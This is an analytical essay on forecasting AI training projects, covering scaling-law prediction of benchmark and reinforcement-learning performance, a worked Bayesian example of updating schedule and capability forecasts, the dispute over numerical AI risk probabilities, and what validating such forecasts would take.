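If accuracy rises from 30% to 50% with ten times the compute, the formula predicts 67% after another tenfold increase. Fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted scores on twelve popular benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest error, on a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. The fit excluded runs that scored close to chance, so the method needs pilot models that can already do some of the task.

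These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, kept the training recipe constant and extrapolated only a short way, whereas the 46 tasks included many on which small models show no useful signal. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* had already found that total scores across many tasks were moderately predictable from compute, and scores on single tasks less so. A developer can therefore expect a better forecast of an average over many tests than of a particular new skill.

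Other models' training histories can also help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on published records of how accuracy changed during training. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0%, against 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve. Those records were in effect a large reference class, but a frontier developer's rivals don't publish such records for their own models.

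#### Training by trial and error

Recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate R:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model is halfway between them, and B sets the steepness. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the ceiling usually shows only late in training, so some researchers fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead.

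Early data may not distinguish an S-curve from a straight line. An S-curve with a start of 20%, a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 100 units and a B of 1 gives success rates of 40%, 50% and 60% at 50, 100 and 200 units. A line that rises 10 percentage points with each doubling of units fits those three points exactly. At 400 units the S-curve gives 68% and the line gives 70%, but at 1,600 units they give 76% and 90%.

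In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, both curves fitted the early data almost perfectly. Extrapolations to twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, and doubling is a modest extrapolation compared with the 300-fold gap in Marin's forecast of loss. A forecaster should therefore be much less confident about a finished model's abilities than about its loss before reinforcement learning.

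### One project worked through

Suppose a developer expects to finish its next model in 12 months and outside experts expect it to take 18. Both forecasts have a standard deviation of 3 months. Progress reports in months 2, 4 and 6 imply total durations of 16, 14 and 15 months, an average of 15. The reports' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 2 months.

The two candidate classes differ in how much later projects finish than their early reports suggest. The average delay was 1 month for the developer's four earlier models, with a standard deviation of 1 month, and 3 months for large software projects, with a standard deviation of 2 months. All these numbers are invented.

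With the first class, the corrected reading is 16 months. Its variance is 2.33, which is 2²/3 for the independent errors plus 1² for the error all three reports share. The prior's variance is 9, so the reading gets 9/(9 + 2.33) = 79% of the weight. The table shows the estimated duration, with the chance of finishing within 18 months in brackets.

| | Developer's prior | Experts' prior |
|---|---|---|
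| Before the reports | 12.0 months (98%) | 18.0 months (50%) |
| After, using the developer's earlier models | 15.2 months (98%) | 16.4 months (88%) |
| After, using large software projects | 15.8 months (89%) | 18.0 months (50%) |

Three reports have cut a six-month disagreement to one or two months. For someone who starts with the experts' prior, the choice of class now matters most, since it moves the chance of meeting the deadline from 50% to 88%. The reports can't show which class is right, because under the experts' prior they are almost equally probable with either one. The 88% is also too high, because four past projects are too few to establish a standard deviation of 1 month. Allowing for that uncertainty lowers it to roughly 82%.

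#### The same project's capability

Suppose the target is a time horizon of 32 hours. The developer expects 64 hours and the experts expect 16, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. Tests of three partly trained versions imply final horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours, which average 32 on a logarithmic scale. Each test has an independent error of one doubling.

Software projects have no time horizons, so the second reference class is other developers' models. For the developer's earlier models, the horizon estimates from such tests were right on average, with a shared error of one doubling. Other developers' finished models had horizons twice as long as the tests implied, with a shared error of two doublings.

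| | Developer's prior | Experts' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 64 hours (84%) | 16 hours (16%) |
| After, using the developer's earlier models | 48 hours (78%) | 22 hours (22%) |
| After, using other developers' models | 64 hours (87%) | 21 hours (24%) |

The percentages are the chances of reaching 32 hours. Here the choice of class hardly matters, but the answer still depends on whose prior the forecaster adopted. With the first class, even an unlimited number of tests of partly trained versions averaging 32 hours would leave the estimates at 45 and 23 hours, because the same uncertainty about how a partly trained model's results relate to the finished model's affects every test. For the schedule, unlimited reports would reduce the gap to 0.6 months.

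The contrast comes from assuming that, relative to the uncertainty in the priors, the shared error is small for schedules and large for capabilities. The evidence on scaling makes this plausible for capabilities, but it is less certain for schedules because a developer might repeatedly underestimate how long safety testing will take. Testing the finished model directly, with an error of half a doubling, would bring the two capability estimates within a factor of about 1.3 of each other, but by then the most useful time for a forecast would have passed.

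Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian networks, which make such chains of dependence explicit and update every linked estimate when a new test result arrives. A network could show the developer and the experts that they disagree about the step from loss to ability. Experts would still have to supply the probabilities for that step, and Jackson and colleagues say well-calibrated ones are hard to obtain.

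### The dispute over numerical forecasts

Some researchers think that numbers based on such judgments do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can use past cases, a trusted theory or a record of accurate forecasts to justify a probability to a skeptic. They find none of these for human extinction caused by AI. After months of trying to persuade each other in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for that risk by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

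They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take on the order of a trillion questions to tell who is better by Brier score, or a hundred million with a score that punishes confident errors more heavily. If they answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will ever have.

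Much of this argument doesn't apply to a single project. Meeting a deadline isn't a one-in-a-million event, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones from people with a good record of forecasting them. They also accept estimates of the risk from large asteroids, which scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Scaling laws similarly extrapolate from small training runs to large ones, so a forecast of loss has the kind of support they ask for, though a forecast of what the finished model will do in the world has much less.

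Their objection to vague outcomes is more serious here. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by scores on graduate exams. They agree with the 96% but think the definition is too weak to matter for policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. So a project could meet its benchmark target and still produce a model that can't do the work its developer had in mind.

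#### Decisions and probabilities

The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose backup computing capacity costs $20 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if the project runs past 18 months. A company minimizing its expected costs should buy the backup only if the chance of a delay is above 20%. If it declines, it is acting as if the chance is no higher than that.

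The company only needs to know whether its chance of missing the deadline is above or below 20%. In the worked example, if the company uses its earlier models as the reference class, the chance is 2% or 12%, depending on the prior, so it should decline either way. If it uses software projects instead, the chance is 11% or 50%, so whether it should decline depends on the prior.

This reply shows that decisions involve implicit probabilities, but not that the probabilities are any good or that a government may impose burdens on people because of them. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of forecasts in public policy, and they grant that forecasts may help companies. Yet a reader commenting on their essay noticed that they were confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If forecasts in this area are as unreliable as they argue, their own forecast needs the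 same scrutiny.

Stating numbers also makes forecasters accountable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that published probabilities show over time who is consistently accurate, and that they can complement scenario planning. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that analysts also express uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability. The range of answers from robust Bayes is one example.

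Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners prepare for a range of scenarios and agree in advance on what would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. They add that a 20% forecast is of little use to someone who can't tell whether their own decision would change it. This is another reason to give a separate probability for each course of action the developer might take.

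### What validation would take

A fair test would start with the forecaster registering both the prior and the likelihoods before the project begins. For each planned report, the forecaster would state how probable various readings would be if the project took 12, 18 or 30 months. Each project produces several readings, so a study could find bad likelihoods sooner than it could judge the final forecasts, although readings from the same project share errors.

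The milestones must also stay fixed. The study needs a release event that outsiders can recognize, a frozen version of the capability test and a judge who doesn't work for the developer. Canceled projects have to stay in the sample. Companies will want to keep progress data private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, but they could deposit it with a third party that publishes it after the release. Managers may also act on a forecast and change the result. Withholding the forecasts from managers at some randomly chosen projects would show how large this effect is.

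A test of the method should compare each updated forecast with the prior alone, an extrapolation of progress alone, and the average of past projects. The oil and gas trial did not include the comparison with the prior alone.

The largest obstacle is that there are too few projects to tell whether a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval for each project's finishing date, but each interval has only a 60% chance of containing the date. With ten projects and a pass mark of seven hits, this overconfident forecaster would pass 38% of the time and a calibrated one 88%. With forty projects and a pass mark of 29 hits, the overconfident forecaster would pass only 7% of the time and the calibrated one 91%.

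Those figures assume that the projects are independent. If every pair of results has a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because all developers buy chips from the same suppliers, forty projects carry about as much information as eight independent ones. At that correlation, no number of projects can carry more information than ten independent ones.

Showing that updating beats a simple alternative could take even more projects. If updating improves the score by half a standard deviation of the differences between projects, about 25 independent projects would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. An improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 155 projects to detect with the same probability.

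Researchers can get more cases by testing the parts of a forecast separately. Universities and open projects such as Marin could register forecasts of loss for hundreds of small training runs, and construction firms could register forecasts for data centers. Neither would test the step from loss to ability at the frontier, which is the step where the worked example was most sensitive to the prior. Five developers that each began two comparable projects a year would need four years to supply forty cases, and by then AI development may have changed so much that the first projects no longer resemble the last.
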